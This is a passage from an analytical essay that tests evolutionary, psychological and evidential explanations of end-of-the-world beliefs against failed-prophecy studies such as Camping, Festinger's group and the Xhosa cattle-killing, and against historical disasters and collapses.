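An evolved alarm and a mental shortcut could both lead people to tell a pollster that the world is about to end, so what believers do is more revealing than what they answer. If the belief works like an alarm, it should respond to how much harm a false alarm or a missed threat would do, and it should make people protect themselves. A belief that is a by-product of storytelling need not do either. The predictions of the four accounts differ on at least five points.

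| Question | Need account | Vigilance account | Bias account | Evidence account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does belief vary with the cost of error? | Only with what the believer would lose by giving it up | Yes: people take alarm more readily where a miss does more harm, and less readily where false alarms cost more | No: it varies with how vivid and common the story is | Action varies with the cost, but belief follows the evidence |
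| Does it lead to protective action? | When the action itself gives a role or company | Yes, even at a low probability, if the action is cheap and works | Seldom, or haphazardly | Yes, in proportion to the danger and to how well the action works |
| Does it weaken after failure? | Not while the reward lasts | Slightly after one false alarm, more after many | Only until the next good story | Yes |
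| Does it rise with danger? | It rises with distress, whatever the cause | It rises with signs of danger, including misleading ones | It rises with talk about danger | It rises with the danger, as far as people can know it |
| Is its content about hazards or about the saved and the damned? | The saved and the damned | Hazards that people can escape | Whatever people remember and repeat best | Hazards, with some idea of how they would do the harm |

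The vigilance and evidence accounts both predict that people will take precautions against an unlikely danger, so to tell them apart we have to ask how likely people think the danger is. Vigilance and bias are harder to separate, because both can produce false beliefs. The clearest difference is that vigilance should respond to the stakes, so researchers can change the consequences of a wrong belief and see whether people still hold it. In the Zurich experiment, people changed their guesses when the stakes changed, but they were guessing about a die. In May 2011, a group of economists had the chance to run a similar test on beliefs about the end of the world.

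### The Camping experiment

Harold Camping ran Family Radio, a Christian network that spent tens of millions of dollars publicising his prophecy that the world would end in 2011, including on 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries. He reached that year by counting 7,000 years from Noah's flood, which he dated to 4990 BC. He taught that the saved would rise to heaven on 21 May and that everyone else would suffer on Earth until God destroyed it on 21 October. Money would be useless to both groups after 21 May, so a follower who believed him should have preferred a few dollars before that day to any sum after it.

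Augenblick and colleagues offered people that choice. On 8 and 15 May they set up a table outside a Bible class that Camping taught in Alameda, California. For comparison, they recruited Seventh-day Adventists outside a church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon and judge the world, but they believe that nobody can know the date.

Each participant looked at 50 amounts between $1 and $500 and circled every one she would rather receive in four weeks than take $5 at once. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether her choices would count. If they did, the researchers drew one of the 50 amounts at random. If she had circled it, she got a cheque for that amount post-dated by four weeks; otherwise she got a $5 cheque dated that day. Since she could not influence the draw, she did best by circling exactly the amounts she preferred.

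The team analysed the choices of 23 followers of Camping and 29 Adventists. (They had excluded two people who turned out not to be members, a mother who approached her daughter about the experiment, and the daughter.) The median Adventist would wait four weeks for $7, which is normal for such experiments. Of Camping's followers, 22 turned down every amount below $500, and the other would wait for $200.

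We can work out how sure a person must be to refuse so much. Suppose she is as patient as the median Adventist and would wait for $7 if she were certain to be around to spend it. If she thinks the Rapture has a 50 percent chance of coming first, she should need $14 to wait. At 90 percent she should need $70, and only at about 98.6 percent would she need $500. The followers had also told the researchers that they were certain, and their choices support this. They chose privately, so they were not refusing the money to impress one another.

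The researchers also varied how much money people could expect to lose by acting on the belief. For some participants, the choice counted if one coin landed heads, and for others only if all four coins did, which happens about 6 percent of the time. Someone willing to wait for any amount above $5 would have received $79 on average whenever her choice counted. If the world went on, refusing to wait therefore lost her about $37 on average in the one-coin condition and less than $5 in the four-coin condition. The followers' choices did not differ between the two conditions.

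This is a poor fit for an alarm with a low threshold, which makes people act on weak suspicions without convincing them that the danger is real. A follower who thought the Rapture had a 10 percent chance of happening might have made peace with an estranged brother as a precaution and still circled every amount from $8 upwards, since taking the $5 gave her no protection. Camping's followers were nearly certain, and they held to their belief when it cost them money.

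The sample was small, and the researchers say they might have needed more people or larger stakes to detect an effect of price. Ethics rules kept them from offering sums like $5,000. But the study would have detected a large loss of confidence, because a follower whose belief fell to 90 percent would have waited for $70. Selection may also have skewed the results, since about half of the people who read the consent form declined to take part, some because the draw looked like gambling or like work on the Sabbath. The researchers think these were the stricter believers. But people who attend the prophet's own Bible class a week before the date are surely more committed than the average listener to his station.

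A defender of the vigilance account has a better reply. Perhaps an alarm drew these people to Camping, and months of study among other believers then turned suspicion into certainty. The experiment tested them only after that, so it cannot rule this out. Or perhaps believing was itself the precaution. The researchers' model resembles Pascal's wager in this respect. It supposes that people choose to believe fully because they think salvation requires it, and accept that they will save too little money as a result. In the model, a higher price turns waverers back into sceptics. If the model is right, there were no waverers at Camping's Bible class.

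The evidence account explains this case poorly. Most of the Adventists had heard of the prophecy and accepted the same Bible, but very few believed that 21 May was the day. Camping's followers had to explain away verses such as Matthew 24:36, which says no one knows the day or the hour. But the experiment measured only how strongly they believed, and the bias account and the need account could both explain how they came to believe.

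### Professing the belief and acting on it

Many more people say that the end is near than behave as Camping's followers did. The Adventists put the chance of Judgment Day in their lifetime at about 40 percent on average, yet they treated money due in four weeks like anyone else. Their choices are consistent with sincere belief. If we spread 40 percent evenly over forty years, the chance in any four weeks is below 0.1 percent, which should raise the extra money they ask for to wait by less than a cent. A sincere belief without a date can therefore make almost no difference to what a person does next month. It should affect how much she saves for old age, but the experiment did not test that. The same reasoning applies to the more than a quarter of Billet's respondents who expected the end within their lifetime.

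Someone who accepts a date next week has no such excuse. Before the Rapture that Joshua Mhlakela predicted for 23 and 24 September 2025, TikTok users posted about it roughly 300,000 times. Some said they had left their jobs or sold their cars and other possessions, and some wrote notes for those who would be left behind. Many others made jokes, so the number of posts doesn't show how many people believed him, and no economist tested their belief by offering them $5. Of the preparations people described, only the notes would have protected anyone if he had been right.

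Some groups have taken precautions that could have worked. In 1962 the psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published a study of a Pentecostal congregation whose leader, "Mrs. Shepard", made prophecies that seemed to foretell a nuclear war. The members built and stocked fallout shelters fifty miles from a city they expected to be bombed. On 4 July about 135 people went in and stayed for 42 days (findings retold in Melton 1985, *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*).

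For someone with forty years left to live, six weeks underground is worth the trouble if the chance of dying in a nuclear war during those weeks is above roughly 1 in 350, assuming the shelter works. That is about 2.5 percent a year, which was not an absurd estimate at the time. Judged by behaviour alone, this congregation fits the vigilance account, and even the evidence account, better than any other group that has waited for the end. But an observer could not have told from their behaviour that the members were acting on Mrs. Shepard's prophecies, and not on anything they had learned about missiles. They also expected God to give them miraculous powers of healing after the war, so that they could lead a worldwide revival.

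### The Great Disappointment

William Miller's followers had to decide three times what to do when a predicted date passed. Miller read the "2,300 days" of the Book of Daniel as years and calculated that Christ would return in about 1843. When that failed, his followers adopted a new date in 1844, and then another, 22 October. Melton, a historian of American religion, estimates that Miller had about 50,000 followers.

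On that day the believers in Port Gibson, New York, gathered in Hiram Edson's barn. They waited until midnight, and at dawn some of them went home. Edson led the others in prayer and then set out to comfort other believers nearby. On the way, he decided that Miller had found the right date but the wrong event. The Millerites had pictured Christ as a high priest who would step out of a temple in heaven and come down to Earth. Edson now thought, though nobody on Earth could check it, that on 22 October Christ had instead entered the inner room of that temple, where he had work to do first.

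The people who accepted Edson's idea became the Seventh-day Adventists. Others calculated new dates, including one in 1854, and after each failure fewer people accepted the next. Still others gave up dates but went on expecting Christ at any time, as Miller did until he died in 1849.

The Adventist church grew from about 3,500 members when it formally organised in 1863 to more than 16 million by 2012. Nearly all the later members joined after the church had explained 1844 away and stopped setting dates. The growth shows that a movement can outlive a failed prediction, but it is little evidence of how the 50,000 people who had lived through the failure felt afterwards.

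### The flood that did not come

The Millerites were one of the examples that led the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter to a famous theory. In 1954 the three read a newspaper story about Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a Chicago suburb who believed that beings from outer space sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. The beings had warned her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and promised to rescue her followers in flying saucers first. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group and pretended to believe.

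Their book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), argues that a failed prophecy can make believers more fervent if five conditions hold:

- they believe with deep conviction;
- they have taken steps for the belief that are hard to undo, such as leaving a job;
- the prediction is specific enough for events to refute it;
- events do refute it, and the believers recognise this;
- other believers support them.

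When the date passes, believers who have sacrificed a lot for the prediction suffer from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding ideas that conflict. They cannot bear to give up the belief, and they cannot deny that the world is still there. So they find an excuse for the failed prediction and look for converts, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it.

In the book, events follow the theory closely. The group avoids publicity before the date. On the night of 20 December, its members remove the metal from their clothes, including zips, and wait for a saucer at midnight. None comes. At about four in the morning Martin begins to cry, and at 4:45 she receives a message that the group has spread so much light that God has called off the flood. The same day, members who had been turning reporters away start to telephone the newspapers.

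Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compares this story with the researchers' notes, some of them from a recently unsealed box of Festinger's papers. The notes contradict the story on three main points.

The group had been looking for converts all along. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's most important follower, had sent out two announcements of the flood, and a UFO magazine printed both. He and Martin had also planned a book of her teachings, and parents near her home had complained that she was promoting her beliefs to their children. Kelly also compares how *When Prophecy Fails* treats two visitors. In early December a man came to sell cemetery plots, and Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. *When Prophecy Fails* places his visit in a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, after a first saucer had failed to arrive, Martin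 lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book cites this as an example of intense recruiting.

The researchers also shaped what they were observing. Martin believed that Riecken was an important spiritual figure and called him "Brother Henry". When the saucer did not come, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead followed, and Riecken said he was struggling with doubt and asked for help. Laughead gave a speech about how he had given up almost everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened at once and began writing the message that God had spared the world. Another observer, Liz Williams, invented a prophetic dream about a flood and faked messages from space.

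The belief did not last. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a spaceman to pick her up physically. The group broke up, and in the 24 volumes of her later teachings she never defended the prediction or the message that replaced it. The psychologists' own accounts also conflict. The 1956 book reports 33 people at the meetings in Michigan, where Laughead lived, and describes only eight as heavily committed. A year later, Festinger wrote that the group had 25 to 30 members and that they had believed completely.

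Kelly's evidence on recruiting and interference is very strong because it comes from the researchers themselves. His claim that belief died is more debatable. Martin reinterpreted the prophecy in her remark to the magazine, much as Edson did, and Laughead told the same reporter that perhaps "our spirits" had been lifted. Laughead and his wife never formally recanted, and in May 1955 they waited for another saucer on the word of another medium. Martin went on receiving messages from space until she died in 1992. Melton's article opens with one from 1985 that warns of winds, fires and floods. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas says that Kelly might have paid more attention to how the leaders' belief in UFOs deepened after the failure. Gulyas also doubts that the study's flaws do much to weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance.

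Kelly answers that Festinger set the standard himself. Festinger thought the Millerites should have given up only their own sect's teaching in 1844, not Christianity, so only Martin's prophecy and the excuse for it should count. That is a fair reply to Festinger, but to understand why people expect the end of the world, we need to explain the broader belief. Martin stopped defending her date but went on expecting disasters for another thirty years.

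### Do groups survive a failed prophecy?

Most researchers who looked for Festinger's effect before Kelly opened the archive did not find it. When Mrs. Shepard's congregation came out of its shelters, reporters were watching, but the members made no special effort to win converts. Two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses, published in 1970 and 1989, found that failed predictions hurt recruitment. Kelly counts the shelter study among the cases in which conviction did not endure. But in Melton's account, Mrs. Shepard asked her people, "Did you have victory?", and they answered that they did. They then reread the prophecies, found that no attack had been predicted for that summer, and concluded that God had been testing them. The group did not recruit as Festinger's theory predicted, but it seems to have kept its belief. Stone (2009), in *Prophecy and Dissonance*, complains that scholars have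 reduced Festinger's theory to whether believers seek converts.

Melton rejects the claim about recruiting but thinks that the groups generally survive. He argues that outsiders see the prediction as the whole religion, while for members it is one part of a religion that also gives them a worldview, rituals and friends. When a prediction fails, members decide that the event took place invisibly, and they meet to pray, sing and encourage one another.

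One example is the English prophet Joanna Southcott. In 1814, aged 64, she announced that she would give birth to a holy child called Shiloh, and several doctors said she was pregnant. No child came, and she died soon afterwards. A disciple, George Turner, then taught that Shiloh had gone to heaven straight from the womb, and most of her followers stayed. But Turner also predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820. When that prediction failed too, he lost his authority to a rival, who said the child would come after a period of testing of unknown length.

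In a 1999 review, the sociologist Lorne Dawson also concluded that many groups survive, but he warned against relying on Martin's group, in which a large share of the members were researchers.

Kelly argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) that survivorship bias has misled Melton and Dawson. A group that lasts leaves books, buildings and members to interview, while one that breaks up in a month may leave nothing. Suppose 100 groups set a date and 80 of them dissolve when it fails. If scholars hear of nine in ten of the survivors but only one in ten of the others, they will know of 18 groups that survived and 8 that dissolved. They would then estimate the survival rate at about 70 percent, when it is actually 20 percent.

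Even among the published cases, Kelly finds that the most common outcome is that the group ends. Of the five groups that Melton gives as examples of survival, Kelly found that two had fallen apart at once and one had lost many members, and he could not establish what happened to a fourth. Dawson's list of survivors includes a Canadian group that was already defunct, according to the source Dawson used.

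Kelly has shown that the old evidence that groups survive failed prophecies is weak, but a failed prophecy did not necessarily cause every breakup. He notes that local flying saucer clubs in the 1950s often lasted only a few months because of personal quarrels and disagreements about saucers. To measure the effect of a failed date, we would have to compare groups that set one with similar groups that did not, and count how many of each were left after a year or two. Nobody seems to have done this. Members can also keep their beliefs after their group breaks up. Several of Martin's followers had explored similar ideas before they met her, and some went back to them when she had gone.

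Kelly also argues that groups do better after a failed prophecy if it came from a widely accepted source, such as the Bible, than if it came from one person's revelations. This would explain why Miller's followers fared better than Martin's. The Millerites could blame Miller's reading when Christ did not come and keep their faith in the Book of Daniel, while Martin's followers could only ask the beings who had misled them about the saucers.

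### Failing again and again

Most of these studies follow believers through a single failure. If expecting the end is a form of vigilance, one false alarm should make little difference, but a long run of them with no real danger should make people respond less. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) followed a small Baha'i sect in Montana, led by a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, for long enough to check this. Between 1980 and 1995, Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, set twenty dates for the last battle or for disasters leading up to it.

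The first prediction was of a nuclear war on 29 April 1980. Jensen urged his followers to build and stock fallout shelters, and three of the researchers sat in the shelters with them that night. After nothing happened, the branches in Wyoming and Arkansas disbanded. By 1986, when Jensen predicted that Halley's comet would hit the Earth, the members had dismantled the shelters, including his own. He now said that they could use the tunnels under the local university if necessary, and that three days would be enough to collect supplies. In the 1990s Chase predicted smaller disasters, mostly a nuclear bomb in New York. From 1993 the two men began to hedge before the day came, as ordinary members had done for years.

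The leaders never admitted defeat. Balch and colleagues list seven kinds of excuse, including that the event had happened spiritually, that the date had been miscalculated, and that God was testing his people. When terrorists bombed the World Trade Center with ordinary explosives in February 1993, Chase found a verse in Daniel that added three months to his failed date of November 1992 and claimed success. After each failure, the leaders sent out more press releases and urged members to find the 144,000 people who would enter God's kingdom. The two leaders, at least, behaved much as Festinger's theory predicts. Unlike their followers, they had also publicly staked their reputations on the dates.

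The followers slowly stopped preparing but did not leave. They professed loyalty to Jensen and the faith, discounted each new date in advance, and got on with their lives. Their behaviour changed as the vigilance account predicts, though anyone who had learned from experience would have changed in the same way. What they said about the end hardly changed, and the need account explains that better, since the sect also gave them potluck dinners, weekly meetings and friends. Whether people stop heeding official warnings after false alarms is a different question, because few people get their friends through the agency that issues the warnings.

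Martin's group also used the number 144,000, which comes from the Book of Revelation. Laughead told five teenage boys who came to her house that only that many would be saved, which she called "pretty select". Jensen warned of nuclear war and Martin of a flood, both hazards that an alarm might plausibly respond to, but when they wanted recruits, they talked about who would be saved.

Camping's followers began revising his prediction within hours of its failure. Augenblick and colleagues collected 1,538 posts from the followers' online forum, covering the month before 21 May and the month after. Camping had taught that the Rapture would start where the sun first set that day, around New Zealand. Two hours after that sunset, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the true time was midnight in Jerusalem, and eight other posts soon agreed. When midnight passed in Jerusalem,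 somebody pointed out that they had forgotten daylight saving time, which gave them another hour. New dates followed, usually no more than a day away, until Camping announced on 23 May that a spiritual judgement had taken place.

Mhlakela made a similar correction in 2025, saying that his dates followed the Julian calendar, which runs 13 days behind the modern one, so 23 September became 6 October. Nobody has followed up the people who said online that they had sold their cars for him. Augenblick's team had promised its participants anonymity and could not trace them either, so we do not know how many of the 23 who were sure of 21 May still expected the end a year later.

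## Have fears of the end followed real disasters and collapses?

Harold Camping's followers faced no special danger on 21 May 2011, the day they expected the world to end, but many other people who expected the end were living through war, famine or plague. If real danger leads people to expect the end, they should expect it more often in bad times, and their fears should be about the danger they face. To test this, we need to know how often societies have collapsed and what the people in them believed at the time.

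### How often states fall

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied hundreds of premodern states (324 over five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*). They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to measure how the risk of death changes with age. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. Chinese dynasties lasted about 300 years at most, according to Washington State University. The Tang ruled for 289 years and the Ming for 276.

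The team found the same pattern in a second database, Seshat, which covers 291 societies. But according to the website Resilience, an earlier study of 42 empires found that age did not affect the chance of collapse, so an empire was as likely to end in its first year as in its hundredth.

Gaps in the records could produce part of the apparent rise in risk as states age, because a state that lasts 30 years leaves fewer inscriptions and chronicles than one that lasts 300. Suppose every state has a 1 in 200 chance of ending each year, whatever its age. Of 100 such states, about 22 will fall in their first fifty years. If historians know of only half of those 22, they will count 11 failures among 89 states, or 12 percent. In the next fifty years, about 17 of the remaining 78 will fall, or 22 percent, so the risk will seem to have nearly doubled even though it has not changed. Still, gaps could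 explain a rise that goes on for two centuries only if historians were also missing many states that lasted a century or more.

Average lifespans in collections of historical states run from about two to a little over three centuries. If a state has a 1 in 250 chance of ending each year, someone who lives under it for fifty years has about an 18 percent chance of seeing it fall. A Roman or Chinese subject who expected the state to fall in her lifetime would probably have been wrong, but the worry was reasonable.

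That figure is too high as a measure of collapse, because a state can end without collapsing. A new dynasty may keep the old tax collectors, and two kingdoms may merge through a marriage. *Questioning Collapse* (2010), edited by the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, argues that many societies said to have collapsed actually reorganised. Millions of Maya, for instance, still live where the famous Maya cities stood. None of these events came close to killing everyone, so they are little help in estimating the background rate of human extinction.

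Luke Kemp, a Cambridge scholar who worked on Scheffer's study, takes the argument further in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which covers more than 440 societal lifespans, according to Hardcover's catalogue entry. According to an admiring review in Publishers Weekly, Kemp blames out-of-control oligarchy for the breakdown of "Goliaths", his term for large societies built on hierarchies. Because Kemp worked on both the study and the book, they do not confirm each other independently. His explanation is also hard to test, because nearly every large premodern state had a rich ruling class, including those that lasted for centuries.

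Kemp's most surprising claim is that collapse is "often a good outcome for most people", according to the bookseller Past Forward's summary of *Goliath's Curse*. He points out that people grew taller and healthier after Rome fell. But bones from later generations can't show what the fall did to the people who lived through it. If war and hunger kill a third of a population, the survivors' grandchildren may eat better because fewer people share the land.

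If Kemp is even partly right, the rich had the most reason to fear collapse, and they also wrote most of the texts that describe it. In the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, an ancient Egyptian poem about a country in ruins, the speaker complains that poor people have become rich. A farmer who had stopped paying taxes might have described the same years more favorably.

### Rapa Nui and the Americas

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is the best-known cautionary tale about collapse. According to the "ecocide" theory, the islanders cut down their forests as their population grew to about 15,000, then fell into famine, war and cannibalism in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s estimated the population at 1,500 to 3,000, so if the theory is right, it had fallen by 80 to 90 percent.

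Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, tested the theory that Easter Island's population crashed in the 1600s, using DNA from 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. When a population shrinks sharply, the survivors' descendants share more of their ancestors, and this shows in their DNA. The team simulated island populations with and without a crash and compared the simulated genomes with the real ones. The simulations without a crash matched best, and the team could rule out any crash that left half the islanders or fewer, though a smaller fall remains possible. The population seems to have grown slowly after people settled the island around 1250. The genomes can't show how much the islanders damaged their environment, and the trees did disappear.

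The documented collapse of Easter Island's population came much later than the one in the popular story. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders, and smallpox then reduced the population to about 110. Nobody on the island could have foreseen the ships that brought these disasters, although the popular story teaches that the islanders should have seen their ruin coming.

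Historians agree that the population of the Americas collapsed after 1492, but disagree about how many people died. Estimates of the population before Columbus run from about 10 million to more than 100 million. Many scholars think that around nine in ten people died within about a century, mostly from smallpox, measles and other diseases that Europeans brought. War, forced labour and hunger made the diseases deadlier.

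Fear of the end matched this danger poorly. In a book of prophecies he compiled around 1501, Columbus calculated that the world had about 155 years left. The Aztecs feared that earthquakes, not disease, would destroy their world. Decades after the conquest, Aztec elders told the friar Bernardino de Sahagún about eight omens that had come before the Spanish, including a flame in the sky and a temple that caught fire by itself. Some historians think people made up these omens afterwards to make sense of the defeat.

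In Peru, people came to expect an end after conquest and repeated epidemics. In the 1560s, preachers of a movement called Taki Onqoy ("dancing sickness") told listeners, many of whom had already lived through the worst, that the old gods were about to defeat the Christian God and sweep the Spaniards away.

### Earthquakes and faith

Historians can dispute any single case, so a comparison of many places is useful. *Acts of God?* (Bentzen, 2019), a study by an economist, compares how religious people are in areas with more and less earthquake risk. It uses surveys of about 424,000 people in 96 countries, and Bentzen could match about half of them to a district. Within the same country, people were more religious in districts closer to high-risk earthquake zones. The effect of one standard deviation of risk was about 80 percent as large as the well-known difference in religiosity between women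 and men.

Districts near a fault may differ from others in many ways, so Bentzen also followed districts over time. In 39 cases an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more struck nearby between two surveys, and people's average rating of God's importance in their lives rose by 1.8 percentage points. In 327 cases without an earthquake, it fell by 0.2 points. The number of cases is small, but survey answers were unrelated to earthquakes that came later, as we would expect if the earthquakes caused the change. The effect faded with time.

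People did not go to church more often after an earthquake, so they were probably not looking for food or shelter there. The risk of storms, which forecasters can predict, made no difference to faith. Earthquakes raised the importance people gave to God most in places that seldom had them, by 4 points in the simple comparison, and had no clear effect where they were frequent.

Bentzen thinks people turn to religion to cope with shocks they cannot predict, which fits the need account. On the evidence account, a surprising earthquake should change beliefs more than an expected one, but those beliefs should be about earthquakes rather than God. The vigilance account is harder to judge. People with the most to fear from earthquakes reacted least to a new one, but vigilance that adjusts to experience could also weaken where tremors are common.

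The survey questions were about God, not the end of the world, and people can pray more after an earthquake without expecting the world to end. The increase came mainly from believers becoming more devout, and much less from new converts, so disasters may strengthen existing beliefs more than they create new ones.

### The Black Death

In *Disaster and the Millennium* (1974), the political scientist Michael Barkun argued that disasters can lead people to expect the end by destroying their trust in the order they know and making them receptive to the promise of a new one. He expected this to happen where several disasters came close together, people already had a doctrine about the end, a charismatic leader applied it to their troubles, and the community was fairly uniform and isolated. Testing this also requires disasters that met his conditions without producing an apocalyptic movement,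 which are harder to find because a movement that never formed leaves no record.

The Black Death should be one of the best cases for a link between disaster and belief. According to Routt's *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (2008), it killed between 17 and 28 million people in Europe from 1347 to 1353. Europeans already believed in the Last Judgement, and England and France were at war. Many people took the plague as a sign of the end. A Franciscan chronicler in Lübeck called it a mark of the last days but added that only God knew when they would come.

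Lerner (1981), in *The Black Death and Western European Eschatological Mentalities*, searched medieval manuscripts for what people thought would happen next. Christians saw the plague as one stage in the events leading to the end of the world, not the end itself, because they believed that Antichrist, the great enemy of Christ, had to reign first. Most of the prophecies Lerner found also promised a time of peace on earth, either before Antichrist or after his death.

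People often reused old prophecies. One, which began with the felling of the high cedar of Lebanon, had circulated since about 1240. A later version claimed that a monk in Tripoli, in what is now Lebanon, had seen a hand write the message in 1287. Around the time of the plague, somebody changed the year to 1347, apparently because the text mentioned plagues. They left in a prediction that Tripoli would fall, although it had fallen more than fifty years before. Eight medieval copies of this version survive, from places as far apart as Yorkshire, Catalonia and Austria, and Lerner thinks more than a hundred others could have disappeared.

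Historians have often described the flagellants, who walked from town to town whipping themselves, as people who believed the end was near. Lerner found only two sources for this, a song that a later writer attributed to them and a letter supposedly from heaven, whose relevant part was already about 150 years old. He suspects that the flagellants did expect a new age, as he thinks most people who reflected on the plague did. But they marched mainly to do penance so that God would end the plague. They were responding to a real danger, although their penance did nothing to stop the disease and the crowds may have helped spread it.

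Lerner has the impression that the Black Death inspired fewer prophecies than one might expect, though others may be lost or unidentified. He thinks they were meant to comfort people, who can bear a disaster better if they believe it is part of God's plan and will end. The historian Michael Dols, whom Lerner cites, found that Muslims met the same plague without such hopes and with more resignation. Lerner considers the sources too poor for a firm comparison. If Dols is right, Christians and Muslims faced the same danger but expected different things because their religions had taught them different stories.

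### The Xhosa cattle killing

Disaster had a much stronger effect on belief among the Xhosa of southern Africa. From 1850 to 1853 they fought the British, who burned their crops and seized their cattle. In 1853 a ship carrying Friesian bulls brought lungsickness, an incurable disease that killed perhaps 100,000 Xhosa cattle. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500. Drought ruined the harvest, and a new governor, Sir George Grey, set out to break the power of the chiefs.

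In April 1856 a teenage girl named Nongqawuse began to report messages from the spirits of the dead. She said the Xhosa must kill all their cattle, destroy their corn and stop sowing, and then the dead would rise and bring healthy herds. King Sarhili believed her. The dead did not rise on the first predicted date, in August 1856, or on several later ones up to May 1857, and each time the believers blamed those who had kept their cattle. Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, estimates that about 85 percent of Xhosa men took part, that they killed 400,000 cattle, and that 40,000 people starved. At least as many left home to look for food, and the colonial government gave most of the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers and its African allies.

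Belief in the prophecy that led to the Xhosa cattle-killing closely followed disease among the cattle. Peires's *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1986) lists the chiefs who believed and those who refused, and records what each had suffered. Colonial commentators long treated the episode as proof of African irrationality, according to *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (Daily Dispatch, 2026).

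| Chief or group | Lungsickness | Land after the frontier wars | Response to the prophecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarhili, the king | Heavy | Unchanged | Believed |
| Phatho | Heavy | Unchanged | Believed |
| Maqoma | Heavy | Severe losses | Believed |
| Feni | Arrived late | Severe losses | Refused until the disease came |
| Anta | Light | Severe losses | Refused |
| Dyani Tshatshu | Heavy | Unchanged | Refused |
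| Kama | Heavy | Gained | Refused |
| Toyise | Heavy | Gained | Refused |
| Mfengu chiefs | Heavy | Large gains | Refused |

Feni opposed the movement for almost a year, but began to kill his cattle when they fell ill in April 1857, although the prophecy had by then failed several times. Anta's herds stayed healthy, and he never joined. Peires concludes that lungsickness was necessary for the movement but not enough to cause it. The Mfengu, a people allied with the British, lost 90 percent or more of their cattle in some places and still refused to join.

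Gaining land fits the responses better than losing it. Peires finds that losing land does not explain who believed, since Sarhili and Phatho had lost none in the last war. Every group in the list that had gained land refused, and among the chiefs who had gained none, only Anta and the Christian Tshatshu refused to the end. People who had done well under the colonial order had less reason to hope for its destruction. Peires sees a similar division among ordinary Xhosa. The leading unbelievers included men who sold meat and corn instead of sharing them, as custom required, but some of the strongest unbelievers had fought hard against the British.

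Owners also had less to lose by slaughtering their cattle where lungsickness was a greater threat. The meat of sick cattle was inedible and the law forbade people to sell the hides, so before Nongqawuse spoke, some owners were already killing their herds early. A man who expected lungsickness to take 80 of his 100 cattle gave up only 20 by killing them all, while a man with a safe herd gave up 100. The smoke detector principle predicts that the first man would obey a doubtful prophecy more readily. Destroying the grain and leaving the fields unsown turned the loss of the herds into a famine, and the principle does not justify those decisions because lungsickness did not affect crops.

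The Xhosa were right that they were in great danger. But many believed that disease came from witchcraft and wrongdoing, which had polluted the cattle, and given that belief, sacrifice was a sensible remedy. How well they responded depended more on understanding the cause of the danger than on detecting it.

### A warning that worked

People on the island of Simeulue, off Sumatra, drew a much more useful lesson from a disaster. In 1907 a tsunami killed between 50 and 70 percent of the islanders, according to *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* (2026). The survivors told their children and grandchildren about the *smong*, as they called it, in stories and songs that taught them to run to the hills at once if the ground shook hard and the sea then drew back.

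On 26 December 2004, an earthquake of about magnitude 9 struck near Simeulue. McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues (2006), in *How an oral history saved thousands on Indonesia's Simeulue Island*, report that waves more than ten metres high reached Langi, a village in the north of the island, less than ten minutes after the shaking stopped. The waves destroyed the village, but nobody there died, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2024), one of whose members visited. Every survivor whom McAdoo's team interviewed on the island knew the oral history and what to do. Even a warning system that responded in 15 minutes would have been too late for Langi.

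Seven of Simeulue's roughly 83,000 people died in the tsunami, or about 1 in 12,000. Across Aceh, the province that includes the island, the government counted 129,775 dead and 38,786 missing. That was roughly 1 in 25 of Aceh's about four million people, although many of them lived far from the sea. The government listed 44 deaths on Simeulue, but that count probably includes people who died in another earthquake in March 2005.

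The tradition explains only part of the difference. In the south of Simeulue, where more people live, the waves averaged only three metres. Researchers credit the folklore "partly", according to The World's *Some people on Indonesia's Simeulue island relied on folklore* (2024). The fairest comparison is with villages that also faced large waves soon after the earthquake, such as Jantang on the mainland, where McAdoo and colleagues found far more deaths.

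Not everyone on the island believed the story. One man, who had moved there from the island of Nias and heard about the *smong* from neighbours, went down to the shore in 2004 to see whether it was true. He believed it when he saw a large dark wave coming. The 1907 tsunami had struck Nias too, so people whose ancestors lived through a disaster do not always inherit a warning about it.

The story also became less accurate over time. Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Legend that Saves Lives* reports that people merged two earthquakes from 1907 into one. This did no harm, because the story saves lives by teaching people to run uphill when the ground shakes and the sea retreats. People can notice both signs themselves, and running uphill is quick and effective. The tradition names no date, so a century without a large wave did not refute it.

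Researchers went to Simeulue because so few people had died there, so we should be careful about generalising from this success. People on another coast may have kept a similar story for centuries and climbed a hill after every strong earthquake without a tsunami ever coming, and nobody would have gone to interview them.

### Prophecy in quiet times and disasters without prophets

Danger does not always lead people to expect the end of the world, and people sometimes expect it in safe times. By 1818, when the United States was at peace, William Miller had calculated his first date for the end, about 1843. Most of his followers joined after the financial panic of 1837 began a long depression, which may help explain why people listened to him but not why he made the prediction.

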